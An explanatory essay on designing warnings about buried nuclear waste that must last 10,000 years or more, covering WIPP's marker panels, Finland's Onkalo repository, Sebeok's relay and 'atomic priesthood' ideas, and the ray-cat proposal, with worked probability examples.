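# Warning the far future about nuclear waste, and what it teaches about passing on values

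## Why anyone tried to write a warning for 10,000 years

Nuclear power stations and weapons programmes produce waste that stays dangerous for longer than any written language has lasted. Several countries plan to bury the worst of it deep in rock and seal it there permanently. People may want to dig or drill at the site thousands of years from now, and warning them will be difficult because they may share no language, religion or government with the people who buried the waste. Since 1980, engineers, linguists, archaeologists and others have proposed stone monuments, messages that each age rewrites for the next, a body of guardians that renews its own membership, and cats that change colour near radiation. Philosophers who care about the far future, and researchers who ask which values AI systems will carry forward, have since faced versions of the same problem.

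### What the rock can and can't do

A repository is a deep underground site where operators seal radioactive waste permanently. Under US federal regulations, which the eCFR publishes online, the term covers the engineered barriers and also the part of the surrounding rock that isolates the waste. Thomas Sebeok (1982), in *Pandora's Box*, listed the usual barriers from the inside out: the solid waste in its capsule, a backfill that lets little water through, and then the long route that groundwater would have to take back to the surface. (Sebeok was a semiotician at Indiana University, that is, a scholar of signs, and much of the thinking in this field goes back to him.)

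The barriers have to last because some of the waste decays very slowly. A half-life is the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays. Mraz (2018), in *Knowledge Preservation for Nuclear Waste Repositories*, gives half-lives of about 30 years for caesium-137, 24,000 years for plutonium-239 and 15.7 million years for iodine-129, all of which occur in high-level waste. After 300 years only about a thousandth of the caesium remains, but after 10,000 years about three quarters of the plutonium and practically all of the iodine are still there. Material that decays slowly also emits less radiation per gram, so the hazard falls a great deal as the short-lived material disappears, but it doesn't fall to zero on any timescale that a government plans for.

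If the waste were kept in a building, somebody would have to go on watching it. *Talking to the Future* (Ptak, 2010) reproduces a passage in which the US planners took it as a ground rule that disposal must not need long-term maintenance or surveillance. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), an intergovernmental body within the OECD, likewise holds today that a repository should be safe without human upkeep. It adds that operators should still preserve the memory of the site for as long as possible, mainly to prevent inadvertent intrusion, which means digging or drilling into a repository without knowing what is there.

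This worry grew as confidence in the engineering grew. According to Mraz, American planners in the early 1980s thought that good siting and technology would very probably contain the waste, so human interference made up most of the risk that remained after closure. For example, a crew looking for minerals could drill through every barrier at once. People could also do harm without touching the repository, for instance by building a reservoir or a large irrigation scheme that changes how groundwater flows. Later calculations for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, which takes waste from US nuclear weapons production, supported this view. *Passive Institutional Controls*, a background chapter on the rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), says human intrusion was the most serious obstacle to showing that the site met the disposal standard.

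Estimates of how often people will drill vary widely. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* gives the EPA's guidance as 3 to 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. Mraz reports a figure of 67.3 based on the historical drilling record around WIPP, and 148 when recent drilling is included. Across these figures, the average time between holes in a single square kilometre ranges from 68 to 3,300 years. All of them extrapolate from a few decades of drilling to 10,000 years, so the spread between them is probably more informative than any one of them.

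The planners were concerned with inadvertent intrusion because they believed that the generation that makes the waste must protect later societies from it, but that later societies are responsible for risks they take deliberately and with full information. Mraz quotes this premise from a 1980 Department of Energy document. A warning therefore has to make sure that anyone who drills knows what they are drilling into, but it doesn't have to stop them.

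### Where the 10,000 years came from

The 10,000-year figure came from regulators. Sebeok traced it to an April 1980 Department of Energy statement and a 1981 working draft of the EPA's criteria. The EPA included it in its final 1985 rule, which requires a prediction of how the disposal system will perform over that period. Sebeok calculated that this was roughly 300 generations and called it "clearly an arbitrary limit". He compared it with the half-life of thorium-232, which he gave as some 10 billion years. When he was writing, Congress was considering a bill on waste that included material expected to stay lethal for 240,000 years, or ten half-lives of plutonium-239.

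According to Mraz, the planners stopped at 10,000 years because they expected decay to have reduced the hazard by then and thought that forecasts of things like climate became too uncertain beyond that point. Both are good reasons for having some cut-off, but neither favours 10,000 years over 5,000 or 20,000. Mraz's own study starts from a million years.

Ten thousand years is also far beyond what anyone can promise to guard. At WIPP, Mraz notes, the law requires active controls (fences, gates, armed patrols) for the first 100 years after closure, which is one per cent of the period. For the other 99 per cent US rules rely on passive institutional controls, meaning measures that preserve knowledge of a site without active guarding. *Passive Institutional Controls* gives the legal list: permanent markers at the site, public records and archives, government ownership and rules on land use,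 and any other method of preserving knowledge about the location and contents. (The third is passive only in a loose sense, since a rule on land use works for as long as there is an office that applies it.)

The EPA required these controls as an extra margin of safety because it knew how uncertain the calculations about leaks were. When the agency asked outside advisers whether a WIPP safety case could count on the controls, the advisers agreed that the controls would probably reduce intrusion but doubted that anyone could rigorously estimate by how much. Some thought that any credit for the controls should cover only a small fraction of the 10,000 years.

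### The Task Force

The Department of Energy created the Human Interference Task Force in 1980, according to the official abstract of Sebeok's report for it, *Communication Measures to Bridge Ten Millennia* (1984). Some popular accounts, including Distillations' *Speaking to the Future* (2022), give 1981. *Speaking to the Future* describes the members as communications experts, archaeologists, social scientists and climatologists, but they also included engineers and nuclear physicists. As *Durability of marker materials for nuclear waste isolation sites* (1983) explains, their job was to find a warning that would stop people from mining or drilling there unaware of the consequences, whether or not any record of the waste had survived.

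Sebeok joined in early 1981, when the engineering firm Bechtel hired him as a consultant. The Task Force submitted its report that September. Sebeok wrote that the Department had still not endorsed it by the summer of 1982. The published version did not come out until May 1984.

That version is the Human Interference Task Force's *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities that could affect geologic high-level waste repositories*, which is more sober than its reputation suggests. The members concluded that planners could make interference significantly less likely, perhaps for thousands of years, by taking proper steps to communicate that the repository exists. They wanted sites far from settlements and natural resources. They recommended permanent markers above and below ground, and records kept in archives in many places, as the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records,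 Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2018) summarises. They also asked for more research on nearly everything, including which messages work, how long materials last, and how messages get passed on.

They also proposed a universal symbol for "Caution: Biohazardous Waste Buried Here". People would have no reason to remember a sign that appeared at only one or two nuclear sites, but also using it at the thousands of ordinary toxic dumps across the United States would keep it in daily use and so preserve its meaning.

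Anyone designing a marker had to decide how much information to put on it. Maureen Kaplan, who studied ancient monuments for the Task Force in 1982, sorted messages into four levels. The first conveys only that something is here, and the second adds that it is dangerous. The third gives the basic facts (what, who, when, why, what to avoid doing), and the fourth is the full technical record. Her difficulty was that an earthwork can last for millennia but can hardly convey more than the second level, while the paper, plastic or electronic media that usually hold a full record are much less likely to survive.

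The 1984 report also contains a warning in pictures, which Ptak reprints. It shows the site with its monuments, the groundwater and the buried waste. Dark material then rises from the waste through the water into vegetables, and a person exposed to it dies. The designers exaggerated on purpose. Contamination would take thousands of years to travel that far, and the picture shows one person in three dying, which they knew overstated the danger. They judged that a truthful timescale would make the picture unclear and seem irrelevant. But they may have underrated the risk that a reader who can measure the contamination, and finds far less than the picture shows, would have reason to doubt the rest of the message.

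Congress singled out Yucca Mountain in Nevada only in 1987, three years after the Task Force's report appeared, so the Task Force was not designing a warning for that site, as the popular story says. In 1982 Sebeok understood that the waste would be buried in salt, at a site not yet chosen, whereas Yucca Mountain is volcanic rock. Sebeok himself proposed the most famous idea from this period, an "atomic priesthood" to look after the secret, though the popular story credits the Task Force. As Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* points out, the idea never entered the final report.

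### How a message gets through, and how it fails

Sebeok's more lasting contribution was a model of what has to go right for a message to be understood. In his model, a *source* forms a message and puts it into a *code*, a set of rules that sender and receiver share. The message travels through a *channel*, such as sound, light or carved stone, where *noise* damages it. A *destination* then decodes and interprets what arrives. All of this happens in a *context*, which includes the setting, other messages nearby, and whatever the receiver already knows and expects.

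His example is an advertisement in the 1981 telephone directory for Durham, North Carolina. The telephone company wants people to call before they dig because some of its cables are underground. The company's management is the source, and the printed page is the channel. The code is English plus a drawing, so that someone who can't read can still understand part of the message. The advertisement also includes a message about the message, which is that readers can call a number for more information, free of charge.

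A warning meant to last 10,000 years can't rely on its readers being able to ask questions or understand its language. An air traffic controller in a thunderstorm can ask the pilot to repeat the instructions and then correct any mistakes, but nobody in the year 12,000 will be able to ask the Department of Energy what it meant. *Passive Institutional Controls* cites an estimate that only about 12 per cent of basic English words will survive to that date, and quotes a few lines of *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight*, written around 1375, to show how much English has changed in 600 years.

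Context may be the worst loss, because people use it to decide whether to believe a message they understand. Sebeok imagines a boy who runs indoors shouting that there's a tiger in the backyard. His mother tells him to stop making things up, but she might believe him if the family lived next door to a circus.

Given all this, what kind of sign should the sender use? Sebeok distinguished three.

- An *icon* resembles its object. The fifty stars on the American flag stand for fifty states, one each. But only someone who already knows some American history can see the likeness, and even a plain drawing can mislead: Sebeok reproduces a sketch of a crowd that could be fighting or dancing.
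- An *index* points to its object or is a sample of it. His example is a tiny box of radioactive waste fixed to a marker, as a sign of the larger quantity below. It needs no shared language, though it does need a reader who can tell what is in the box.
- A *symbol* means what it means by convention alone. The spoken word "dig" has nothing hole-like about it. Symbols can carry far more detail than the other two, and they fail completely once the convention is gone.

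Most real signs mix these kinds. The flag is also a symbol, for example at a military funeral. Sebeok recommended using all the kinds together because each has its own weakness and nobody can predict the context.

### Redundancy

The general name for this strategy is redundancy: carrying the same message in more than one form, so that it survives the loss of some of them. Sebeok took the term from information theory, where it has an exact definition:

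$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the source, which measures how uncertain a reader is, on average, about the next sign. $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy possible with the same set of signs, reached when every sign is equally likely whatever came before. If the signs are completely unpredictable, $R$ is zero, and any damage turns one possible message into another. When the signs partly repeat one another, $R$ is higher and the reader can use the undamaged part to repair the rest. Suppose a sender answers a yes-or-no question by writing the answer three times. The three marks could have carried three separate answers but carry only one, so $R$ is two thirds, and a reader who finds one mark altered can go with the other two. Sebeok valued redundancy so highly because it lets readers repair a message on their own, when nobody will be able to ask the sender.

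At a repository, the whole warning is repeated. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three inscriptions in three languages each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being readable in the distant future. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 87.5 per cent. With ten inscriptions, it would be 99.9 per cent.

But this multiplication is valid only if losing one inscription makes the loss of the others no more likely. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a cultural break so deep that nobody afterwards can read any old language. Each inscription still has a 50 per cent chance of working overall if it has about an 83 per cent chance when there is no break. The chance that at least one of the three works is then just under 60 per cent. Adding more inscriptions barely helps, because the figure can't exceed the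 60 per cent chance that the break never happens.

How differently the copies can fail matters much more than how many there are. Three languages carved on the same granite are all lost if the granite is destroyed, and all need someone who can read. A picture, a sample of waste and a text have less in common, which is the best argument for Sebeok's mixture. But all three still need someone who recognizes an old marker as a message rather than decoration. The novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco wrote, in a passage that Progressive Geographies quotes, that even a warning in every known language and sign system "presupposed a form of cultural continuity". Sebeok had similarly concluded that no method could be fail-safe over 10,000 years and that people would have to keep recoding the message.

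## Markers at WIPP, and Finland's reliance on rock

The Task Force wrote for a repository that didn't yet have a site. By the end of the 1980s, WIPP had more than ten miles of shafts, tunnels and rooms in and above a salt bed about 650 metres under the New Mexico desert. Federal rules required markers there, so Sandia National Laboratories, which did WIPP's safety calculations, asked outside experts to consider who might dig at the site over the next 10,000 years and what could warn them.

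### Who might dig

Sandia began with the Futures Panel, sixteen people in four teams. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) explains that no experiment, observation or model could settle what future societies will be like, so the laboratory collected expert judgments, including numerical probabilities. The teams thought the answer depended mostly on technology, population, economic growth, how well information survives, how long governments keep control of the site, and whether anyone finds a way to make the waste less dangerous.

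The teams imagined quite different futures. The Boston team expected drilling for resources around WIPP to stop within 300 years of closure, because the oil and gas would be gone or people would be using something else. One of the two Washington teams expected it to stop at 500 years. The other imagined that a deep tunnel between two cities would happen to cut through the repository.

The Southwest team included an astrophysicist who also writes science fiction. Its report, *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues), describes mining machines that work alone and don't treat radiation as a danger because it doesn't harm them. It also describes a civilisation that collapses and then relearns how to drill before it relearns any nuclear physics. The team put the chance of inadvertent intrusion over 10,000 years at between 1 and 25 per cent.

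The same team found a discouraging example of a marker about six miles from WIPP, where the United States carried out an underground nuclear test called Gnome in 1961. The test left intense, long-lived radioactivity closer to the surface than WIPP's waste. Less than thirty years later, the site's only marker had weathered and moved from its original position, and its text was mostly about the test rather than the hazard.

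### Two designs for one desert

The Markers Panel first met in November 1991. Its thirteen members were split into two teams, which worked separately on the same questions. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) contains both designs. Sandia allowed the teams to recommend against a marker, but asked them to design the best one they could anyway, since the regulations required one.

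The teams agreed on much of the construction. Both wanted large earth banks (berms) around the area above the waste, inscribed granite inside them, small messages buried in the ground, and rooms or structures for longer explanations. They chose materials that nobody would bother to steal, such as local earth and common rock. Both also divided the message into levels. Team B used the four levels described earlier, which Trauth and colleagues credit to one of its members, the anthropologist David Givens, and Team A added a fifth.

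Team A wanted the place itself to put people off. Its recommended design, "Menacing Earthworks", has jagged berms radiating from a square that is empty at the centre. The four corner berms are higher, so that a visitor can climb one and see the whole pattern, and each has a room buried inside that erosion would eventually expose. Before reaching the empty square, the visitor comes to curved granite walls with messages in seven languages and a blank space where later people can add their own. Faces showing horror and sickness flank the short warning. (The same report contains drawings of a "Landscape of Thorns" and a "Spike Field", which people still reproduce as the plan for WIPP. Team A considered both and rejected them.)

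Team B designed something closer to an outdoor information centre. Visitors would cross plain berms about 9 metres high, pass a ring of granite monoliths, and reach a central granite structure with the fullest explanation. The team wanted some monoliths tall enough to stay above drifting sand and others squat enough to be hard to topple. It chose a power of two for the number of monoliths so that people could work out the original layout after some had gone. The berms would contain materials with unusual magnetic and radar properties that aircraft or satellites could detect.

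The teams disagreed about what people share across cultures. Team A believed that people everywhere react similarly to certain landscapes and facial expressions, so a place that feels threatening now will feel threatening in 10,000 years. It trusted pictures much less, because we can recognise the animals in cave paintings without knowing what the painters meant by them. Team B gave pictures a prominent role and didn't try to create a mood. Team A's objection to pictures also seems to apply to its own earthworks, since nobody today can tell from Stonehenge how its builders wanted visitors to feel.

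Both teams insisted on telling the truth, unlike the Task Force with its exaggerated picture of poisoned vegetables. Team B argued that readers who catch one false statement may disbelieve everything else, so it marked only the ground directly above the waste. If the markers covered the whole 16 square miles the government set aside, someone could drill near the edge, find nothing and stop believing the warning. Team A's approach fits this principle less well. In one of its draft texts, the team admits that after 10,000 years the waste will be no more hazardous than the ore it came from, yet its jagged berms would look just as menacing then as on the day of closure.

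The most famous words from the study are "This place is not a place of honor". Team A drafted them to state what the whole site should convey without language, through its shape, materials and arrangement, not as an inscription. Its short inscription begins "DANGER. POISONOUS RADIOACTIVE WASTE BURIED HERE" and tells people not to dig or drill before the year 12,000. The longer texts are just as matter-of-fact. One tells readers who notice unusual sickness in the region to look for unsealed boreholes and failed seals, and to close them with the best technology they have.

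### What the experts thought the chances were

In January 1992 the panel estimated how well its designs would work. A specialist in decision analysis helped each team turn its beliefs into probabilities. The experts first judged how likely the markers were to last, and then how likely potential intruders were to understand them if they lasted. They gave separate answers for societies with more technology than ours, about the same, or less. When judging understanding, they also distinguished between five reasons for digging, including water, minerals and archaeology. Team A's six members answered individually, while Team B agreed on a single set of figures.

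The hardest case is a society with less technology than ours that drills for water 10,000 years after closure. For a warning to work, the markers have to persist and the drillers have to understand them, so the two figures multiply:

$$P(\text{persist and understood}) = P(\text{persist}) \times P(\text{understood} \mid \text{persist})$$

The experts gave the second figure on the condition that the markers were still there, so this multiplication doesn't assume that the two events are independent, unlike the earlier one for separate inscriptions.

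| Judgment by | Markers persist | Drillers understand, if they persist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ast (materials science) | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Brill (architecture) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Goodenough (anthropology) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Kaplan (archaeology) | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Newmeyer (linguistics) | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Sullivan (astronomy) | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Team B, by consensus | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

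Four of Team A's six members thought their own design had less than a 2 per cent chance of warning these drillers. Brill's estimate for the same markers is 67 times Ast's. Nearly all of that gap comes from their disagreement about whether anyone will understand the message, rather than whether the structure will last.

The two teams disagreed about whether markers would be more likely to survive in a society with advanced technology. Most of Team A thought markers would last better if technology declined, because an advanced society could choose to clear the whole site. Team B gave markers an 85 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years under advanced technology, but only 40 per cent under primitive technology.

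The figures are much higher for the near future. Team B's estimates for drillers with today's technology, 500 years after closure, multiply to 81 per cent. Two of the Futures Panel's teams expected the search for oil and gas to end by about then, so the experts had most confidence in the markers for the period when companies are most likely to drill.

All of these numbers are the experts' judgments. Nobody has tested a marker for 10,000 years, and there is no record of similar projects to check the experts' accuracy against. Each figure also assumes a particular level of technology, so estimating the overall chance of success requires judging how likely a society with that technology is.

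The results also look better than they should because Sandia's study assumed that people who know what is buried will leave it alone. Sandia had asked both teams how likely people were to act on a warning they understood, but both declined to give a number. Team A argued that the rules cover only inadvertent intrusion, and that anyone who understands the message and drills anyway does so deliberately. Team B said it couldn't guarantee that any message would deter a human being.

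This is a defensible reading of the regulation, and it fits the planners' premise that later societies are responsible for the risks they take knowingly, but it is a weak prediction. If one in four people who understood the warning drilled anyway (an invented figure), Team B's 12 per cent would fall to 9 per cent.

### What became of the plan

In its 1996 application to open WIPP, the Department of Energy proposed markers, archives and continued government ownership of the land. The rules allowed it to assume in its safety calculations that these passive institutional controls would prevent some intrusions, though for no more than several hundred years. *As Permanent as Practicable* (Klein, Van Luik and Patterson, 2016) reports that the Department asked to assume a 99 per cent cut in the likelihood of human intrusion for the first 700 years after closure.

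The EPA refused in May 1998. Its reason was procedural: the Department had not derived the figure through a formal elicitation of expert judgment, as the agency had expected. The refusal was therefore not a finding that markers don't work. Still, the Markers Panel's own numbers wouldn't have supported the claim. No member put the chance of the markers persisting above 99 per cent even 200 years after closure, and the chance of their being both present and understood has to be lower than that. (The comparison is rough, because the Department was also counting on archives and land ownership.)

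WIPP opened without the credit. Klein and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Department, list parts of the plan that have since become infeasible. Salt turned out to be unsuitable for the berms. The quarries and equipment that could have produced granite blocks of the required size no longer exist, and engineers doubt that the monoliths would last for thousands of years even if they could be built.

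They also went back to the Gnome marker, which by 2015 had more than a dozen bullet holes and had lost a plaque. Cattle had pushed it out of place by scratching themselves on it. From this and other damaged monuments, including the Buddhas of Bamiyan, they concluded that planners should aim for 1,000 years and let later generations decide whether to continue.

Their evidence is one-sided, since a list of wrecked monuments can't show what share people wreck. The pyramids at Giza have stood among people for some 4,500 years. But a pyramid can survive without its message, and the one success they cite supports that distinction. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, old stones warn of tsunamis, and the villagers also taught the warning in school. They heeded it, came through the tsunami of 2011, and have since put up a new stone.

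Wagner (2015), in *Risk Considerations for WIPP Passive Institutional Controls*, a presentation for Sandia, raised the possibility that building the monument may create more danger than it removes. Quarrying, hauling and erecting enormous stones can injure or kill workers now. The calculations for WIPP, which assume no benefit from markers, show no significant risk to future people even if they accidentally drill into it several times. Wagner recommended weighing these risks before the final design is settled, but did not recommend dropping the requirement for markers.

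The Department has to complete the marker design before WIPP closes, which Wagner expected to be decades away, and install the markers before active guarding ends. So nobody has to erect a permanent marker in the 2020s, and the 1996 plan serves as a placeholder until the Department chooses a design.

### Onkalo

Finland has put its effort into the barriers. Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto, is a repository for spent fuel from the country's nuclear power stations. Finnish Energy's *Safely in the ancient bedrock* (2023) traces the method to a Swedish concept. Workers put the fuel in a canister with a cast-iron insert for strength and a copper shell to resist corrosion. They weld the lid shut and check the seam with ultrasound. They then place each canister in its own hole in the floor of a tunnel about 430 metres down and pack bentonite clay around it. The clay swells when wet, which closes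 gaps and slows any water that might reach the copper or carry material away from it. The bedrock is the final barrier, and is 1.9 billion years old according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026).

Nobody can test a canister for as long as it has to last, so researchers have looked at old metal. The Swedish warship Kronan sank in the Baltic in 1676, and one of its bronze cannons corroded little during three centuries in the seabed clay. Natural copper metal has survived in some rocks for many millions of years. These cases show that copper can last extremely well where little oxygen reaches it, but not how often it does, because people only find the metal that survived. The cannon also differs from a canister, which is welded and holds hot, radioactive fuel, and 300 years is a short period to extrapolate from.

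On 4 August 2026, Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, found that the facility met its safety requirements. STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Later that month Posiva, the company that runs Onkalo, drilled the first hole intended for a canister. Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) announced that on 22 October the government had granted the facility the world's first operating licence for the final disposal of spent fuel.

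World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, or about 3,300 canisters. STUK has to inspect the facility before Posiva can start, and Posiva gave no start date. By 24 November, when World Nuclear News' *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant* (2026) appeared, Posiva had completed a first test transport of the cask that will carry fuel to the packing plant but had not begun disposal. It expects to continue disposal until the 2120s and then backfill and close the repository.

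### Whether to mark a site at all

Two of the Futures Panel's four teams advised Sandia to leave WIPP unmarked, because a monument would draw curious visitors. The Markers Panel's figures give this worry some support. For a society with less technology than ours, 10,000 years after closure, Team B gave the markers a 40 per cent chance of persisting, and archaeologists a 45 per cent chance of understanding them if they did. That implies an 18 per cent chance that archaeologists would understand the markers and a 22 per cent chance that they would find and misread them. Misreading would do harm if it led people to dig where they otherwise wouldn't have.

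But curious people would still have to dig through 650 metres of rock and salt to reach the waste. People who can dig that deep probably have considerable technology, and the panel thought such people much more likely to understand the warning. Leaving out the monument wouldn't hide the site, either. Team A pointed out that the disposal work will permanently mark the ground anyway, and Team B expected later societies to be able to find the filled shafts.

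One argument for marking a site is that drillers can't avoid waste they don't know about. Companies were already mining and producing oil around WIPP, so Team B rejected the advice to leave it unmarked. A crew that has come for oil doesn't need a monument to attract it, so for that crew a marker can only help. This argument is weaker at Onkalo, where the crystalline bedrock holds no oil or gas.

People may also need to find the waste on purpose, and they can't if their society has forgotten the site. They might have to repair a leaking seal, or they might want to use the waste, which some of the Southwest team thought likely to become a valuable resource fairly soon.

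A repository should be designed so that its safety doesn't depend on memory. This principle is also used to argue for leaving a site bare, but it doesn't count against adding a marker. Swiss law, for example, provides for permanent marking of deep repositories, although the Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *How to Keep the Memory of Nuclear Waste Alive* explains that their safety must not rely on it. WIPP's calculations likewise assume no benefit from markers. The American and Finnish approaches are therefore more similar than they look, since both count on the repository to be safe if everyone forgets it.

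The case for marking seems stronger at WIPP, at least for the first several centuries, when people are most likely both to drill there and to understand the warning. The experts' figures for the remaining thousands of years vary too widely to settle the question.

Finland has not decided to forget Onkalo, although it has a reputation for having done so. Paju (2022), in *Forgetting the nuclear waste repository for good as the Finnish approach?*, interviewed people at the regulator, the ministry and Posiva, among others. They mostly thought that preserving knowledge was important but was a task for the distant future, around the time of closure, and they were unsure who was responsible for it. Some argued that records were enough, because a marker could become dangerous once people had forgotten or distorted its meaning. Posiva's licence application of December 2021 didn't deal with markers,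 which came up only in a supporting report on future human actions.

Finland's decisions concern records. A 1991 government decision required information about the waste packages to be preserved permanently. Under the rules of STUK (2018), the disposal site is entered in the national real estate register once disposal is complete. The 2026 licence also requires Posiva to specify and store the essential data so that the state, which becomes responsible for the fuel after closure, can use them. An entry in a land register attracts no visitors and can stop a driller who applies for a permit, but only while an office still keeps the register and people consult it.

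## Messages that people must renew: relay, priesthood, ray cats and the Swedish file

A land register lasts because clerks keep copying and correcting it. Sebeok wanted people to treat the warning in much the same way, rewriting it every few generations so that nobody has to read a dead language. But people would have to keep rewriting it for 10,000 years, and the later proposals differ mainly in how they would get people to do that.

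### The relay system

Sebeok divided the 10,000 years, or about 300 generations, into periods short enough to foresee. The people who close a repository would write only for their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, so they could use modern English and pictures that everyone understands, such as cartoons and stick figures. Next to the warning they would put a request to renew it in about 250 years, using whatever signs worked best by then. The renewed warning would include the same request for the people living 500 years from now, and so on. Archives would get similar instructions, but their keepers would also correct and expand the technical record as science improved.

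He justified this with the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in an isolated system doesn't decrease. The argument is loose, because a language in use is not an isolated system, but the change from Anglo-Saxon to modern English is reason enough to keep rewriting the message.

How likely is such a relay to hold? At 300 generations in 10,000 years, three generations take 100 years, so a warning that lasts exactly as long as its authors planned needs about 100 hand-offs. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each hand-off succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ of them succeed is

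$$P = p^{\,n}$$

With 100 hand-offs at 99 per cent each, $P$ is about 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each hand-off would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time. With Sebeok's own interval of 250 years, the relay needs only about 40 hand-offs. At 99 per cent each, it has a 67 per cent chance of success, and a 90 per cent chance requires about 99.7 per cent at each hand-off. The message would also have to stay readable for two and a half times as long as it was designed to, but it probably would, since most English speakers can still read a text from the 1770s.

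This sum describes a single message and treats the first failure as final, which is too pessimistic. People can keep several copies, for a start. Three separate chains of 100 hand-offs, each at 99 per cent, have a 75 per cent chance that at least one gets through. If the keepers also compare their copies at every renewal and replace any that has gone missing, the warning disappears only when all three fail in the same period. The chance of that is one in a million per period, and the relay as a whole succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time. So repair matters much more than the number of copies. (As with the three inscriptions, a shared disaster spoils the sum: a 0.1 per cent chance of one in each period brings the relay back to about 90 per cent.)

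People can also rediscover a message after the relay has broken. The last warning would still be there, and a scholar might learn to read it, as Champollion learned to read hieroglyphs in 1822. Suppose that in each century people have a 1 per cent chance of losing a known warning and a 5 per cent chance of recovering a lost one. In the long run they would know about the site 83 per cent of the time. But each period of ignorance would last 2,000 years on average, and anyone who drilled during one would have no warning.

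Nobody can say which of these figures is closest, because there is no set of comparable relays from which to estimate $p$. Sebeok worried most that future people might understand the request and not bother to follow it, and he admitted that nothing in the relay could make them comply.

### The atomic priesthood

Sebeok's remedy started from the myth of Pandora, which people have retold in many versions since Hesiod. He proposed that planners invent a legend and a ritual about the repository for people to retell and repeat every year. These wouldn't depend on one language or place, although he expected their original point to fade somewhat as they crossed borders.

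The legend would lay a "false trail", so that most people would stay away from the site out of superstition, without knowing anything about radiation. A commission of physicists, experts in radiation sickness, linguists, anthropologists and others would know the real reason to stay away. It would choose its own members and stay independent of government. It would also make sure that people renewed the warning in each period, by appealing to the law or to morality, or perhaps by hinting at supernatural punishment.

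There is very little evidence that a plan like this could work. The folklore specialists Sebeok consulted knew of no precedent. The nearest parallel they found was the curses on some pharaohs' tombs, which didn't stop the robbers. But Sebeok presumed that the robbers couldn't read, so the curses may have failed simply because they were written, and a legend the robbers had heard since childhood might have worked better.

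The Task Force left the priesthood out of its final report, but the idea continued to attract critics. In *"Atomic Priesthood" is Not Nuclear Guardianship*, the Jungian psychotherapist Susan Garfield (1994) objected that Sebeok had never questioned his assumption that people couldn't face the truth. She was writing as the US Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, was revealing that the government had exposed people to radiation without their knowledge, which was fresh evidence of what nuclear secrecy could hide. Garfield warned that a group with exclusive control of information can use it to hold power over everyone else. She also doubted that the legend would last, citing a conference in Oslo on the same problem, which had concluded that nobody can create a myth deliberately and that an artificial one may not survive without some evidence behind it.

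Sebeok called "priesthood" "merely a colorful term" for a self-perpetuating committee independent of government, so popular accounts that say he wanted to found a church go too far. But his text does include the invented legend, the ritual and the supernatural threat, and deceiving the public is as much a problem for a committee of physicists as for a priesthood.

Secrecy also makes the relay less reliable. If only the committee knows the truth, few copies exist and nobody outside can notice the committee's mistakes. Such a relay is close to the single chain with a 37 per cent chance, and much worse than one in which many people can correct one another's mistakes.

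One argument for entrusting the warning to a religious body is that religions have outlasted most states. But many religions have died out too, and an institution can survive without preserving its message. Arsen Darnay, a novelist whom Sebeok credits with an earlier version of the idea, explored this problem in a short story, "Aspic's Mystery". A monk in the distant future finds an old document about creating a priesthood to watch over the waste, and decides that "waste" must be a code word. His order worships plutonium and regards radiation sickness as holy. The story illustrates a failure that the arithmetic leaves out, because an order like this could complete every hand-off on time and still pass on the opposite of the warning. Isaac Asimov had already imagined the political danger in *Foundation* (1951), where rulers use a priesthood of atomic science to control neighbouring planets.

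Garfield wanted guardians who work openly, teaching people about the waste, helping them remember it and perhaps monitoring it. She kept the relay, which she considered Sebeok's most creative recommendation, but rejected the secrecy around it. Openness seems clearly better, since anyone who knows the truth can correct an error or restart a lapsed custom. But it doesn't solve the problem of obedience, because open guardians also need successors and somebody to pay them.

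Garfield also opposed burying waste "out of sight, out of mind." But waste that needs regular attention could cause a disaster if its guardians disappeared.

### The ray cat

Two semioticians, Paolo Fabbri and Françoise Bastide, published the idea of the ray cat in 1984 in a German journal, *Zeitschrift für Semiotik*. Popular accounts often credit it to the Task Force, which had submitted its report three years earlier. The English translation of the 1984 article is *Living detectors and complementary signs* (2022).

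Fabbri and Bastide were uneasy about both openness and secrecy. If everyone knew where the waste was, some people might panic and others might stop believing in the danger. A few might want the waste as a weapon, or visit the site because it was forbidden. If only an elite knew, its members might terrorise everyone else whenever somebody questioned their authority. Fabbri and Bastide therefore wanted people to remember that repositories exist and how to detect radiation, but to forget the exact locations.

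This plan needs a detector that lasts. Instructions for building one are too complicated to survive in songs or paintings, so Fabbri and Bastide looked for something that copies itself and suggested breeding an animal that changes visibly near radiation. The change mustn't kill the animal, because people could mistake its death for a natural one and the species has to keep reproducing. A friendly animal such as a cat would be a good choice, since people would want to keep it around. The name "ray cat" would make each new generation curious, and proverbs and stories would preserve what the animal was for.

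The warning works only if the cats still change colour near radiation and people still know from the story that the change means danger. If the trait has a 50 per cent chance of lasting, and the story has a 50 per cent chance of lasting alongside it (again, invented numbers), the warning has a 25 per cent chance.

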